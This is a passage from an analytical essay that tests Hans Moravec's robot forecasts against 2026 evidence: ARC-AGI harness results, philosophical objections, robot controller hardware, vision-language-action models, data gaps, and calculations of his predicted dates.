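OpenAI had complained about the usual harness in July, after GPT-5.6 Sol scored 7.8%. The harness deleted the model's private reasoning after every action, so the model had to work the game out again each turn from past moves and brief notes. Once the record exceeded 175,000 characters, the harness also dropped the oldest part. OpenAI built a version that kept the reasoning and summarised old material instead of deleting it. On the public games, GPT-5.6 Sol's score rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and it produced a sixth as much output.

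ARC Prize then tested Astra with two harnesses, using games that ARC Prize does not publish. The Standard harness carries forward only the notes that the model writes. The Provider Adapter harness keeps the model's hidden reasoning and compresses long histories, much as OpenAI had proposed.

| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
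| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

The harness affected Astra's score more than the amount of reasoning did. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* reports that Astra scored 34 points higher with the adapter and no reasoning than with the Standard harness and maximum reasoning. The adapter was also cheaper at the maximum setting, costing $17,332 compared with $26,098.

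News reports, including TNW's, compare the 99.9% with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%, which came from the Standard harness. When both models used that harness, the score rose from 7.8% to 62.7%, still an eightfold gain in two months. The scores of 97% to 100% that several companies reached by November need the same caution. ARC Prize's list doesn't give the harness for each score, but its entry for GPT-6 is 99.95%, so it seems to use adapter results where they exist.

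ARC Prize defends the Standard harness as the fair way to compare companies, and thinks a truly general system should succeed with it. This view has some merit, because deciding what to write down is itself a test of abstraction. But the adapter result is the better comparison with people, because human players didn't lose their train of thought after every move. It is also more relevant to robots, since robot makers can use whatever software works best.

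### Skill and the efficiency of learning it

In *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), Chollet argued that being good at a task is different from being intelligent. A developer can give a system almost any level of skill at a task with enough training examples or built-in knowledge, as chess programs show. He therefore defined intelligence as the efficiency with which a system acquires new skills, taking into account what it knew at the start, how much experience it needed and how unfamiliar the tasks were. An exam result, for example, doesn't show whether a student needed ten lessons or ten thousand to pass.

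Astra's results are the strongest counterevidence so far. With the adapter and maximum reasoning, it needed fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels, and about half as many on average. ARC Prize had expected models to keep needing much more exploration than people even after they could solve the games. On OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* page, Greg Kamradt of ARC Prize praised how efficiently Astra learns to solve new environments.

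This answers Chollet only in part, because the comparison counts actions within the game and leaves out everything the model learned beforehand. A language model is trained on far more text than any person could read in a lifetime. People also bring experience and whatever evolution built into their brains, so a completely fair count may be impossible. People still use far less energy. ARC Prize estimates that the electricity equivalent of a brain playing one game would cost less than a tenth of a cent.

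Small systems can learn a good deal from little data. In *44% on ARC-AGI-1 in 67 cents*, Vakde reports training a small network from scratch on about a thousand puzzles, which took an hour and a half on one graphics card. The network reached 44% on the public ARC-AGI-1 puzzles but only 7% on ARC-AGI-2. It is far less skilled than a commercial model, but it learned from a tiny fraction of the data.

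Efficiency in Chollet's sense matters a great deal for a robot, because real-world experience is slow to gather and attempts can break things. A robot that needs ten thousand attempts to learn to use a new tap isn't much use, however skilled it eventually becomes. Astra's low action count is encouraging, but its games, unlike a kitchen, had fixed rules and definite goals and waited for the player to move.

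### Models that write their own simulations

Moravec imagined a reasoner using a simulation that observations keep correcting. Astra did something similar in another test, except that it wrote the simulation itself. It could write and run programs, and it used them to build a working model of each game. For a maze with guards, it wrote a program to find routes, then added rules for combat, then modelled how the patrolling guards moved. It wrote another program to check its predictions against what happened in the game.

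Similar behaviour had appeared earlier in the year. According to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol*, Claude Opus 5 translated games into algebra and worked out equations for reflections without being told to.

Explicit reasoning programs may also still be useful. Case and Danger's *Understanding is Compression, Problem-Solving is Search, Intuition is Pattern-Matching* presents a program with no neural network that searches for short rules to explain each puzzle. It solves 13.33% of the public ARC-AGI-2 puzzles, using 30 seconds of ordinary processor time on each. Combined with the neural network that won the 2025 contest, it scored 31.53% on the contest's leaderboard. The network had won with 24%, though possibly on different puzzles. Moravec was therefore probably right that symbolic reasoning would be useful as part of a larger system, though he expected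 the other part to be a monkey-like robot rather than a network trained on data.

### Objections in principle

Some philosophers and scientists have argued that no amount of engineering will give a computer a human mind. Moravec's position depends on two assumptions, that the mind arises entirely from physical law and that a computer can simulate physical law. As evidence for the first, he pointed to programs that recognise speech, fit parts together by feel and classify chemicals by artificial smell, since these suggest that simple functions can combine into higher ones. For the second, he cited successful simulations ranging from car crashes to the forces that hold protons together.

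The physicist Roger Penrose accepted the first assumption but rejected the second. His argument in *The Emperor's New Mind* (1989) and *Shadows of the Mind* (1994) starts from a theorem that Kurt Gödel proved in 1931. For any consistent set of formal rules rich enough for arithmetic, there is a true statement that the rules can't prove. Penrose argued that a mathematician whose reasoning followed such rules could still use Gödel's method to see that the statement was true, and would therefore know something the rules couldn't establish. He concluded that human insight is not a computation, and suggested that it depends on undiscovered physics in the brain's microtubules.

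The usual reply to Penrose is that the statement is certain to be true only if the rules are consistent, meaning that they never lead to a contradiction. Nobody could check this for rules as complicated as a whole human mind, and mathematicians do contradict themselves. The mathematician therefore knows only that the statement is true if the rules are consistent, and a computer can prove that too. Penrose's objection concerns behaviour, since it implies that people can do some mathematics that computers can't. Even if he were right, it's hard to see why a robot would need this ability for everyday tasks such as cooking.

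The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus also made an objection about behaviour, arguing in *What Computers Can't Do* (1972) that everyday skill doesn't consist of following rules. An experienced driver senses what matters in a situation without going through a list of facts. A program that works from a list needs further rules to decide which facts are relevant, then rules for applying those rules, and so on without end. Dreyfus thought people avoid this problem because they have bodies, needs and a lifetime of practical involvement with the world.

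Neural networks are the best reply to Dreyfus's argument, because they learn from examples without anyone writing down the rules. Dreyfus may still have been right about the programs of his time, and Moravec made a similar criticism when he accused McCarthy of copying only the conscious part of thought. But language models are evidence against the claim that a machine needs a body to use common sense, at least in conversation. Dreyfus's argument remains more persuasive for physical skills, because machines have much less recorded human experience to learn them from.

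In *Minds, Brains, and Programs* (1980), the philosopher John Searle argued that running a program isn't enough for understanding. He imagined a man who knows no Chinese, alone in a room with a rule book. People pass in questions written in Chinese, and the man uses the book to match the symbols and pass back suitable answers. To the people outside, the room seems to understand Chinese, but the man understands none of it. Searle agreed that physical processes in the brain produce the mind, but argued that a simulation of them wouldn't, just as a simulated storm doesn't make anything wet.

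Moravec's recipe amounts to a standard reply to Searle's Chinese room argument, which is that the symbols would have meaning if the system were connected to the world through a robot's cameras and arms. Searle had considered this reply and thought it failed, because the cameras would only send the man in the room more symbols, and he still wouldn't know what they meant. Defenders of the reply answer that the man is just one part of the robot, so his ignorance doesn't settle whether the whole robot understands. Philosophers still disagree about this.

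The dispute matters for Moravec's claim that his monkey-like robots would have a kind of consciousness, but not for his forecast of what robots would be able to do. Moravec's test for a missing principle was to look for skills that robots still lack when their computers are fast enough. That test couldn't show whether Searle was right, because Searle allowed that a computer might behave exactly like someone who understands.

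## What robots do with the computing power they now have

A computer small enough to fit inside a robot now has more computing power than Moravec estimated for the human brain, according to its maker's figures. We can therefore apply his test for a missing principle and look for skills that robots still lack.

The test has no deadline, and Moravec allowed more than a decade for turning brain-speed hardware into a humanlike robot, so the absence of one in 2026 proves little. The lower stages are a stricter test. In 2007, the computers in his company's vehicles ran at about the computing speed he assigned to a lizard, so engineers have had almost twenty years to produce lizard-like abilities.

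### A controller faster than Moravec's brain

Nvidia has sold Jetson Thor, a computer for robots, since August 2025. According to Nvidia, companies building on it include Boston Dynamics, Amazon Robotics and 1X. *Introducing NVIDIA Jetson Thor, the Ultimate Platform for Physical AI* (Maheshwari, 2025) lists the top version's speed as 2,070 trillion operations per second, its memory as 128 gigabytes and its power draw as 40 to 130 watts. Nvidia's *Jetson Thor Developer Kit* page lists a price of $5,499.

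Taken at face value, 2,070 trillion operations per second is about twenty times Moravec's 10^14. But that number describes 4-bit arithmetic, in which each number can take only sixteen values. It also includes multiplications by zero that the chip skips, which it can do only if the developer has set half the numbers in a network to zero in a regular pattern. Other ways of counting give very different answers:

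| Operations counted | Per second | Multiple of 10^14 |
|---|---|---|
| 4-bit, including skipped multiplications | 2.07 × 10^15 | 21 |
| 4-bit, without them | 1.04 × 10^15 | 10 |
| 8-bit | 5.2 × 10^14 | 5 |
| 16-bit | 2.6 × 10^14 | 2.6 |
| 32-bit, on the graphics processor's ordinary cores | 8 × 10^12 | 0.08 |
| Instructions on the 14 general-purpose processors | 1.5 × 10^11 | 0.0015 |

The bottom three rows are estimated from the chip's other specifications. The last estimate assumes that each processor completes about four instructions per clock cycle.

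Moravec's typical instruction, adding two ten-digit numbers, takes much more work than multiplying two 4-bit numbers. His own programs, which built maps from camera images, would depend more on the table's lower rows. Thor's general-purpose processors run at 150,000 MIPS, slightly above his 1999 figure for a mouse. For a robot that runs a neural network, the upper rows are relevant, and Thor exceeds Moravec's figure for a human even at 16 bits.

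Real programs run well below the peak speed. Maheshwari rates Thor at up to 7.5 times the speed of Orin, the previous controller, but Thor runs GR00T N1.5, Nvidia's own robot model, only 2.7 times as fast. Memory speed is probably part of the reason. Nvidia plans to sell a smaller version, the T3000, in early 2027. It has less than half of Thor's rated speed but reads memory at the same 273 gigabytes per second, and Nvidia expects it to perform similarly on robot models.

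The price has also risen, whereas the forecast assumes that computing gets cheaper. The kit cost $3,499 at launch, according to Nvidia, and Notebookcheck reports that the company later raised the price by 57% without an announcement. The hardware was the same, so a dollar bought over a third less computing speed than before.

### How a vision-language-action model works

The robots that do best in tests of household chores mostly run vision-language-action models. Black, Brown and colleagues (2025), in *π0.5*, describe one from Physical Intelligence, the American start-up where they work. It controls a robot with wheels, four cameras, a torso that moves up and down, and two arms that end in simple grippers. When someone tells the robot to put the dishes in the sink, it works as follows:

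1. Software cuts the camera images into small patches and converts each patch into a token, a list of numbers that the network can process. It does the same with the words of the instruction and the positions of the robot's joints.
2. The network reads the tokens and writes down the next subtask in words, such as "pick up the plate".
3. A smaller part of the network, the action expert, uses the images and the subtask to produce a *chunk*, a short sequence of movements.
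4. Fifty times a second, the robot takes 18 or 19 numbers from the chunk. They give target positions for the arms, grippers and torso, and a speed for the wheels. Simple control software pushes each joint towards its target. There is no separate program to plan a path or check for collisions.
5. The cameras take new pictures and the process repeats.

In symbols, the model splits one hard prediction into two easier ones:

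p(movements, subtask | images, instruction) = p(subtask | images, instruction) × p(movements | images, subtask).

Once the model has chosen a subtask, the robot's movements no longer depend on the original instruction, so developers can teach the choice of subtasks and the movements separately. A person can teach the model to choose subtasks by talking the robot through a chore, and the model can learn how to grip a plate from a different robot's recordings.

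The action expert uses a method called *flow matching*. During training, the software takes a movement that a person demonstrated and mixes it with random noise:

mixture = τ × movement + (1 − τ) × noise,

where τ is a number between 0 and 1. The network learns to work out from the mixture which way the real movement lies. Suppose the right angle for an elbow is 30 degrees and the random starting value is 80. An ideal network would lower the angle by 5 degrees at each of ten steps and arrive at 30.

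The random start is useful because a task can often be done with more than one good movement. A robot can reach around a glass on the left or right, but averaging the two movements would knock the glass over. With flow matching, different starting values can lead to different complete movements.

The model begins as a network trained on images and text from the web, so it can already recognise a plate. It then learns mainly by imitation. People operate robots by remote control, and training makes the network more likely to produce the movements the operators made in the same situation. Moravec mentioned imitation only for the monkey stage.

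Running such a model takes less computing power than Thor offers. A network with 4 billion parameters that reads 1,000 tokens for each chunk would need 8 × 10^12 operations per chunk, at two operations per parameter per token. If the action expert adds about a tenth and the robot needs two chunks a second, the total is nearly 2 × 10^13 operations per second. That is about a fifth of Moravec's human figure and more than three times his 1999 figure for a monkey.

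### Chores in unfamiliar homes

Black and colleagues trained π0.5 on about 400 hours of recordings from mobile robots in about 100 homes. Those recordings supplied only 2.4% of the examples in the first phase of training. The rest came from stationary robot arms, various laboratory robots, and captioned pictures and questions from the web.

Black and colleagues then took the robots to three real homes that were not in the training data. The robots had to put dishes in a sink, items in a drawer and clothes in a laundry basket, with ten trials of each task in each setting. The score was the share of steps completed, so getting half the dishes into the sink earned about 50%. The researchers report consistent success in all three homes on tasks that took two to five minutes. Physical Intelligence, which was testing its own product, cautioned that the model does not always succeed on the first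 try, and that the aim was to handle new places rather than to learn new skills or show great dexterity.

Ten trials can show that a robot is able to do a task, but not that it is reliable. A robot with a true success rate of only 74% still has a 5% chance of succeeding ten times out of ten. In 1999 Moravec reported that customers wanted six months without trouble. A robot that does twenty chores a day would do about 3,650 in that time, and it would need a success rate of 99.98% to have an even chance of finishing them all without a failure. At 99%, it would fail about 36 times.

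A more informative experiment varied the number of homes in the mobile-robot data from 3 to 104 but gave every model the same number of distinct examples. The researchers tested the models in mock homes on four chores, including making a bed. Performance generally improved as the number of homes rose, so variety helped even without more data. With 104 homes, the model did about as well as one trained on data from the test homes.

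The other sources of data mattered too. When the researchers left out recordings from other kinds of robot, performance fell considerably. Leaving out the web data made no clear difference to the chores, but the robot got worse at picking out kinds of object it had never handled. Training on pictures of an object evidently can help a robot find it.

### New tasks, and tests by outsiders

In April 2026 the company released a successor with about 5 billion parameters. Ai, Amin and colleagues concede in *π0.7* that earlier models often struggled even with instructions from their own training unless developers tuned them for the task. They claim the new model can reliably make espresso, fold laundry, peel vegetables and take out a rubbish bag without such tuning. It also folded a T-shirt using a robot for which the training data contained no laundry, and did about as well as expert operators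 on their first attempts with that robot.

According to The Decoder's *Physical Intelligence shows robot model with LLM-like generalization, flaws included*, Physical Intelligence credits the training method more than the network's design. The developers added failed and clumsy attempts to the training data, with labels for speed, mistakes and quality on a scale of one to five. When the robot works, they ask for high quality. A second network generates an image of how the scene should look at the end of each subtask, because words like "open the fridge" do not specify how to grasp the handle.

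Physical Intelligence's *π0.7* (2026) calls its results "the first signs of compositional generalization", meaning that the robot combines skills it already has to do new tasks. In one example, the robot loaded a sweet potato into an air fryer, but a person first coached it through the task one instruction at a time. The developers could then use a record of this coaching to train the part of the model that chooses subtasks, after which the robot could work alone. The robot did generalise its movements to a new appliance, but it relied on a person for the plan.

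Google DeepMind made a similar claim in March 2025, saying that Gemini Robotics had more than doubled the performance of other leading models on its own test of generalisation. A ratio like this is hard to interpret, because a robot whose success rate rises from 20% to 40% has doubled its score but still fails most of the time.

Tests by outside groups have found lower performance, though on different tasks and mostly with older models. In 2025 a group at the University of Pennsylvania ran more than 300 trials of an earlier Physical Intelligence model on tasks the group chose, and on average the robot got a little over 40% of the way through a task. That year's BEHAVIOR Challenge set fifty long household tasks in a simulated home. The winning team built on π0.5 and scored 26%, with credit for partial success. The simulated tasks may be harder than the company's, and simulators get some physics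 wrong. Still, robots that can tidy a sink in a new home are not yet close to doing housework in general.

### Moravec's stages, skill by skill

The table compares the job that Moravec set for each stage with what robots now do.

| Stage | Job for the robot | Position in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Guppy | Find its way through unfamiliar buildings | Largely achieved on flat floors |
| Lizard | Do almost any simple chore by a fixed program | Many chores, learned from examples, with too many failures |
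| Mouse | Improve through reward and punishment | Achieved for selected tasks with developers in charge |
| Monkey | Learn quickly by rehearsing in a simulation | Parts of the method exist |
| Human | Reason abstractly and generalise | Achieved by language models, but not yet in a robot's everyday work |

The guppy stage is the clearest success. Manufacturers made about 33 million wheeled robots in 2025, according to the Epoch AI report *How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?* (Denain and Rivière, 2026). Most were vacuum cleaners, and many current models map a home and return to a dock to recharge, as Moravec had imagined.

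At the lizard stage, the new models are more adaptable than Moravec expected but less predictable. Unlike a robot with a fixed program, one running π0.5 can work in a kitchen that nobody described to it, but nobody can predict when it will make a mistake, such as dropping a plate.

Developers use reward to improve robots. In November 2025 Physical Intelligence announced a method for training its models by reinforcement learning, so that they work faster and fail less often. In the published work, engineers choose the task, run the training and install the result, whereas Moravec's mouse-like robot would have learned while working in its owner's kitchen.

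The picture-drawing network in π0.7 only partly reaches the monkey stage, because it draws one picture of the desired result for each subtask and does not compare alternatives. Developers also train robots in simulators, but usually before the robots start work rather than during it.

Animals do far more than Moravec's jobs require. A mouse climbs, squeezes through gaps, turns a seed in its paws, builds a nest from whatever it finds and feeds itself for months. Some legged robots can cross rubble and get up after a fall, and other robots can handle delicate objects, but no robot is known to combine the mouse's skills or to look after itself for nearly as long. Nobody may have tried hard to reproduce some of these skills because they have little commercial value, but robots still can't reliably handle unfamiliar objects, a skill with enormous commercial value.

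### Too little recorded experience

The most popular explanation is a shortage of data. In August 2025 the roboticist Ken Goldberg argued in *Science Robotics* that robots have a "100,000-year data gap", the time a person would need to read the text used to train a large language model. A model trained on 15 trillion tokens uses about 11 trillion words of text, which would take about 89,000 years to read at 240 words a minute, day and night.

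Goldberg's figure of 100,000 years is 876 million hours, roughly two million times the 400 hours of mobile-robot data used to train π0.5. The start-up Generalist said in November 2025 that it had trained its GEN-0 model on 270,000 hours of people and machines handling real objects, and was adding 10,000 hours a week. Those 270,000 hours are about 0.03% of Goldberg's figure, and collecting the rest at 10,000 hours a week would take about 1,700 years.

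The comparison is crude because a robot's cameras record far more in an hour than a reader takes in, although most of it repeats. Robots also don't have to learn everything from other robots, as the experiment with web data showed. Goldberg's figure is therefore more useful as a rough measure of the gap between the two fields than as a target.

Goldberg's remedy is to use ordinary engineering to make robots useful now, so that they collect data while earning money, as driverless taxis and parcel-sorting robots already do. This resembles Moravec's plan to fund each generation of robots with sales of the previous one. But robot vacuums, the only household robots that have sold in the tens of millions, mostly collect data about floors, and robots can't learn to use their hands from that data.

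### How fast the number of robots could grow

A large fleet could close the gap quickly. Three million robots, each working eight hours a day and recording everything, would collect 876 million hours in 37 days. Denain and Rivière estimate that manufacturers produced about 16,000 humanoid robots in 2025, and a fleet of that size would take nearly nineteen years at the same pace.

Denain and Rivière find that humanoid production has been doubling every six months, but they distrust this trend because it starts from almost nothing. Most buyers want the robots for research or publicity, since most humanoids "can't do much genuinely useful work". To see how fast production could grow if that changed, they imagine robots becoming able to do most manual jobs and demand soaring at the end of 2027.

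Factories would delay the response. A new one takes at least six to nine months to build in China and usually two years or more in the West. The scarcest parts would be precision reducers, the gearboxes that convert a motor's fast, weak rotation into slow, strong movement at a joint. The world makes about 3 million planetary reducers a year, and a typical humanoid needs six, so the present supply would be enough for

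3 million ÷ 6 = 500,000 humanoids a year,

even if no other industry used any. More dexterous hands would need additional reducers and lower the limit.

Denain and Rivière think it is clearly achievable, with new factories and more suppliers, to produce 1.5 to 3 million humanoids a year by the end of 2030. They consider 5 to 10 million plausible and think more than 15 million would take unusual luck. These figures depend on the imagined jump in ability. Without it, few customers will buy robots, and the robots that could supply the missing data won't be built.

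### Hands and touch

Rodney Brooks disputes Moravec's claim that robot arms were already good enough for manual work. In *Why Today's Humanoids Won't Learn Dexterity* (2025), he points out that a human hand has about 17,000 touch sensors of several kinds. He describes an experiment in which a person takes about four times as long to take a match from a box and light it when their fingertips are numb, although their muscles and brain are unchanged.

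Brooks argues that collecting more video won't solve this problem. A video of someone opening a jar shows where the fingers go but not how hard they press or when the lid begins to slip. Engineers had good ways of recording sound and images before neural networks learned from the recordings, but Brooks sees no comparable tradition of recording touch.

This objection applies to a lot of the data that companies are now gathering. But a simple way to separate the limits of a robot's body from those of its controller is to let a person operate it. People operated the robots that supplied the demonstrations for π0.5, so we know that two plain grippers can put dishes in a sink and make a bed. When the robot fails at these chores on its own, its grippers are at most part of the reason. Denain and Rivière also observe that better software has often made up for simple hardware. Brooks's case is stronger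 for jobs that are hard for a human operator too, such as lighting a match or finding a key in a full pocket.

A humanoid with better hands is due in early 2027, according to NDTV Profit's *NVIDIA's Latest Robotics Breakthrough Aims To Take Humanoid Robots From Simulation To Reality* (2026). It has a Thor controller and two five-fingered hands that can sense touch. Each hand has 20 independent movements, more than π0.5 controls in a whole robot, and each arm can lift 3 kilograms. A good test of Brooks's explanation would be to compare such a robot with a gripper robot on the same chores, after the same amount of training.

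### Training compute

Robot models use far less training compute than language models. Epoch AI found that the largest models for robotic manipulation typically train with about 1% of the compute of leading models in other fields. It estimates that training the robot model π0.5 took 6.1 × 10^22 operations. xAI's language model Grok 4 took 5 × 10^26, about 8,000 times as many.

Even these estimates probably overstate the contribution from robotics. Epoch AI gives the same figure for π0.5 as for its predecessor, although the newer model was trained on more kinds of data. Most of that figure presumably comes from the vision-language model that both started from.

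Epoch AI concludes that a lack of compute is not holding robots back. Other companies buy a hundred times as much as robot developers do, so the developers could probably get more if they had a use for it. According to Epoch AI's trend line, the training compute of leading manipulation models has grown about 4.5-fold a year since 2018, a rate that gives a hundredfold increase in about three years.

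A lack of data probably keeps developers from using more compute now, since a bigger network would learn little more from 400 hours of recorded chores. Generalist claims that its smaller models stopped improving as it added data, while those with 7 billion parameters or more kept improving. If this holds elsewhere, robot developers will need much more training compute once they have more data.

### A slow controller or a missing principle

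Robots may fail because 10^14 operations per second is too few. Estimates of the computing power needed for the brain's functions go as high as 10^17 operations per second, hundreds of times what Thor can do at 16 bits. If the high estimates are right, today's controllers are still too slow for Moravec's human stage and probably for his monkey stage.

Robot computers are fast enough to match a mouse's brain. A mouse has about 1,200 times fewer neurons than a person, so even if a human brain needs 10^17 operations per second, scaling by neuron count gives the mouse about 8 × 10^13. Thor performs three times as many at 16-bit precision. Underestimating the brain's computing needs therefore can't by itself explain why robots lack a mouse's skills.

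A robot's controller also doesn't have to run entirely on board. In October 2026 Physical Intelligence began a trial service that runs its models in a data centre for other companies' robots. If the computing power available to run models were the main limit, robots connected to a data centre should be far more capable than robots with only an on-board computer, at least at slow chores where a short delay does no harm. No published result shows a difference that large. The models would have to be bigger to benefit from the extra computing power, and bigger models need more training data, which is scarce.

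That leaves Moravec's missing principle, some basic ability that brains have and computers lack. The best candidate is the ability to learn from little experience. A five-year-old has been awake for roughly 22,000 hours and can clear a table in an unfamiliar house. Goldberg's 100,000 years is about 40,000 times as long. A mouse can look after itself within weeks of birth. So the data explanation doesn't tell us why machines need so much more data than animals do.

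One answer is that animals are born with the results of hundreds of millions of years of evolution. But the human genome contains less than a gigabyte of information, too little to store a long record of ancestral experience, so it must encode something compact, such as a body that is easy to control, a few instincts and a good way of learning. Engineers won't need to discover what the genome encodes if they can give robots the same abilities by training them on more data. Otherwise, it would be a missing principle in Moravec's sense, though perhaps an ordinary learning method that someone could program.

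The evidence so far does not show that data has stopped helping. In Black and colleagues' experiment, robots were still getting better at following instructions about unfamiliar objects at 104 training homes. If a principle were missing, robots would remain unable to learn some skill even as recordings, training compute and robot hands all improved, but none of these has improved enough yet to tell.

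## Working out a date, and how the dates have fared

Moravec chose the date for his forecast by counting how many doublings of computing power separated the computers he could buy from the human brain. The calculation is short enough to repeat with newer numbers, and several of his dates have passed.

### The formula

If the computing power that a fixed sum buys keeps doubling at the same rate, then

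years to go = doubling time × log₂(computing needed ÷ computing available).

The base-2 logarithm of the speed gap is the number of doublings needed to close it. In 1999 Moravec judged the typical personal computer to be at least a million times too slow to match the human brain. A millionfold gap takes 20 doublings to close, since 2^20 = 1,048,576.

| Doubling time | Years to close a millionfold gap | Date, from 1999 | Extra years if the brain needs ten times as much |
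|---|---|---|---|
| 12 months | 20 | 2019 | 3.3 |
| 18 months | 30 | 2029 | 5 |
| 24 months | 40 | 2039 | 6.6 |
| 30 months | 50 | 2049 | 8.3 |

The bottom row is close to the rate for AI chips since the early 2010s.

Moravec thought that computing power for a given price was doubling every year at the time, which gives 2019. In *Robots Among Us*, a manuscript of the same article, Moravec (1999) wrote that another 20 or 30 years at that pace would close the gap. In the printed version, the estimate is 30 or 40 years, with the same doubling times and no explanation for the change. This longer estimate fits a doubling time of 18 months to two years, the pace of earlier decades, and turned out to be more realistic.

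The factor of a million was rounded up. By Moravec's estimate of the brain's computing power, the 500-MIPS laptop in the article was too slow by a factor of 200,000, or 17.6 doublings. Rounding up to 20 doublings added two to five years, depending on the doubling time.

The last column of the table shows why a rough estimate of the brain's computing power was good enough for Moravec. A tenfold error adds only log₂ 10 = 3.3 doublings, however large the gap already is. An error in the doubling time matters more because it affects every doubling. If each one takes 24 months instead of 12, the date moves 20 years later. With 12-month doublings, he would have to have underestimated the brain's computing power by a factor of a million to cause the same delay.

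The result also depends on the price. Moravec chose $1,000 in 1998 because a machine that does a person's work makes economic sense only if it costs less than the person. Somebody with $10 million can buy 10,000 times as much computing, which is 13.3 doublings. At 18 months per doubling, they reach the same speed 20 years earlier.

Nothing in the formula stands for software. It gives a date for the hardware, and Moravec needed separate arguments to date the mind.

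### How Moravec's dates moved

In a 2004 account of his predictions, Moravec recalled that he first estimated the brain's computing power by counting its switching operations, and got about 10^12 a second. By 1974 Intel was putting a whole computer on a chip. He thought an effort on the scale of the Apollo programme could connect a million of these chips in about ten years, for a few billion dollars.

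His 1976 essay was far more optimistic about the cost. Moravec expected the price of computing to fall a hundredfold in five years and another tenfold in the next five, so that $1 million would buy human-equivalent hardware by about 1986. In 1999, 13 years after that date, $1 million would have bought 625 of the $1,600 laptops he mentioned, with a combined speed of about 310,000 MIPS, or about a third of the 10^12 operations per second he wanted.

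Two years later, in *The Endless Frontier and The Thinking Machine*, Moravec (1978) returned to the older trend, in which the price of computing fell tenfold every five years. He predicted that a $10 million computer would be powerful enough by the start of the 21st century. This was very accurate. By his own account, the supercomputers of 1998 cost tens of millions of dollars and ran at a few million MIPS, or roughly $10 million for each 10^12 operations a second.

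By then, though, he had raised his estimate of the computing power needed to match the brain. In the mid-1980s he scaled up from the retina by neuron count and got 10^13. In the 1990s he scaled up by volume instead and got 10^14. The tenfold increase amounts to 3.3 doublings, or about five years at 18 months each.

In the 1978 essay, Moravec also predicted a date for intelligent machines, without using any estimate of computing power. He counted about 300 million years from the first neurons to worms, another 300 million to simple vertebrates, and another 300 million to people. Technology had moved in 30-year steps, from electronic switches in 1920 to computers in 1950 and "semi-intelligent machines" by 1980. Adding another 30 years, he predicted "truly smart machines by 2010".

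| Written | Operations per second for a brain | When the hardware would arrive | Lizard-like robots | Human-level machines |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1976 | 10^12 | About 1986, for $1 million | | |
| 1978 | 10^12 | By about 2000, for $10 million | | 2010 |
| 1988 | 10^13 | Before 2010, for $10 million; by 2030, for $1,000 | | Within about 50 years |
| 1991 | | | About 2001 | |
| 1995 | | | 2010 | 2040 |
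| 1998–99 | 10^14 | The 2020s, for $1,000 | 2010 | 2040 |
| 2003 | 10^14 | 2023 to 2033 | 2020 | Within 50 years |

The 1988 row comes from *Mind Children*. In 2004, Moravec remembered the prediction slightly differently, as a $10,000 computer by 2020 or 2030. The 1995 dates come from *Superhumanism*, a magazine profile (Platt, 1995).

From 1988 to 2004, Moravec kept the date for a $1,000 machine close to 2030. He had raised the target tenfold, but he also thought computing was getting cheaper faster than before, and the two changes roughly cancelled out.

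The predicted dates for robots did slip. In 1991 Moravec expected a thousandfold increase in computing power over the next decade to make reptile-like machines possible. By 1995 he gave 2010 as the date for them. His 1999 article also gave 2010 for lizard-like robots, but in 2003 he wrote "perhaps by 2020". He then put mouse-like robots about 30 years away, monkey-like ones about 40, and human-level ones possibly within 50. The 2008 reprint of the 1999 article kept the 2010 date, although he had given it up five years earlier.

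By Moravec's figures, personal computers went from a million times too weak in 1999 to 100,000 times too weak in 2003, so slow computers can't explain the delay. He also doubled the speed he thought a lizard-like robot needed, but computers needed only one more doubling to reach it. The other eight or nine years must reflect how long he expected engineers and companies to take. Moravec doesn't discuss the change in the 2003 article, but by then he had spent several years trying to turn his mapping programs into a product.

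### When $1,000 first bought 10^14 operations a second

Moravec predicted in 1998 that home computers would reach 100 million MIPS before 2030. Whether that has already happened depends on what counts as an operation. Nvidia's graphics cards provide the clearest record because their peak speeds and launch prices are public.

| Arithmetic | Card | Launch price | Peak operations per second |
|---|---|---|---|
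| 8-bit | RTX 2080 (September 2018) | $699 | 1.6 × 10^14 |
| 16-bit | RTX 2080 Ti (September 2018) | $999 | 1.1 × 10^14 |
| 32-bit | RTX 5090 (January 2025) | $1,999 | 1.05 × 10^14 |

At 8 or 16 bits, a $1,000 device passed Moravec's figure for the brain in September 2018, more than a decade before his deadline. The 16-bit result needs some qualification. Nvidia's own version of the RTX 2080 Ti cost $1,199, and the card reaches its peak speed only when it also rounds its running totals to 16 bits. Keeping the totals at 32 bits halves the speed and moves the milestone to the early 2020s.

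No card had reached the 32-bit milestone for $1,000 by early 2025. But prices had almost doubled since 1998, so the RTX 5090's list price of $1,999 was about $1,030 in the 1998 dollars of Moravec's forecast. On that basis, the card reached the milestone in 2025, at least for anyone who could find it at list price.

Moravec's price series rated computers on general-purpose work, and by that measure the milestone is still far off. A desktop processor with 16 cores, each completing four instructions per cycle at 5 billion cycles a second, runs at 320,000 MIPS. It would need 8.3 more doublings to reach 100 million MIPS. A graphics card also needs a computer around it, which adds several hundred dollars.

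The same devices are much further behind in memory. Moravec estimated that matching the human brain takes 100 terabytes. The RTX 2080 Ti has 11 gigabytes, about 9,000 times less, a gap of 13 doublings.

J. Storrs Hall, who wrote the Foresight Institute post, made a similar forecast in 2007. He took 10^13.5 operations per second, midway between Moravec's two retina estimates on a logarithmic scale, and expected a $1,000 machine to reach it in about 2020. In 2009 he thought graphics processors had overtaken his forecast, because about $500 bought two trillion operations per second. But at that price, 10^13.5 would have cost about $8,000. Nvidia's RTX 3080 reached 3 × 10^13 operations per second at 32 bits for $699 in September 2020, so Hall's original date was almost exactly right.

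### Kurzweil's 2029 and 2045

Ray Kurzweil extrapolated in the same way, but with a higher target and faster growth. In *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines*, Yudkowsky (2021) reports that in 2001 Kurzweil put the brain at 2 × 10^16 operations per second and expected a $1,000 computer to match it in 2023. Kurzweil expected the same money to buy ten billion times as much computing power by 2049. Eliezer Yudkowsky is an AI researcher known for warning that advanced AI could be catastrophic. Most of his essay consists of imagined conversations with forecasters.

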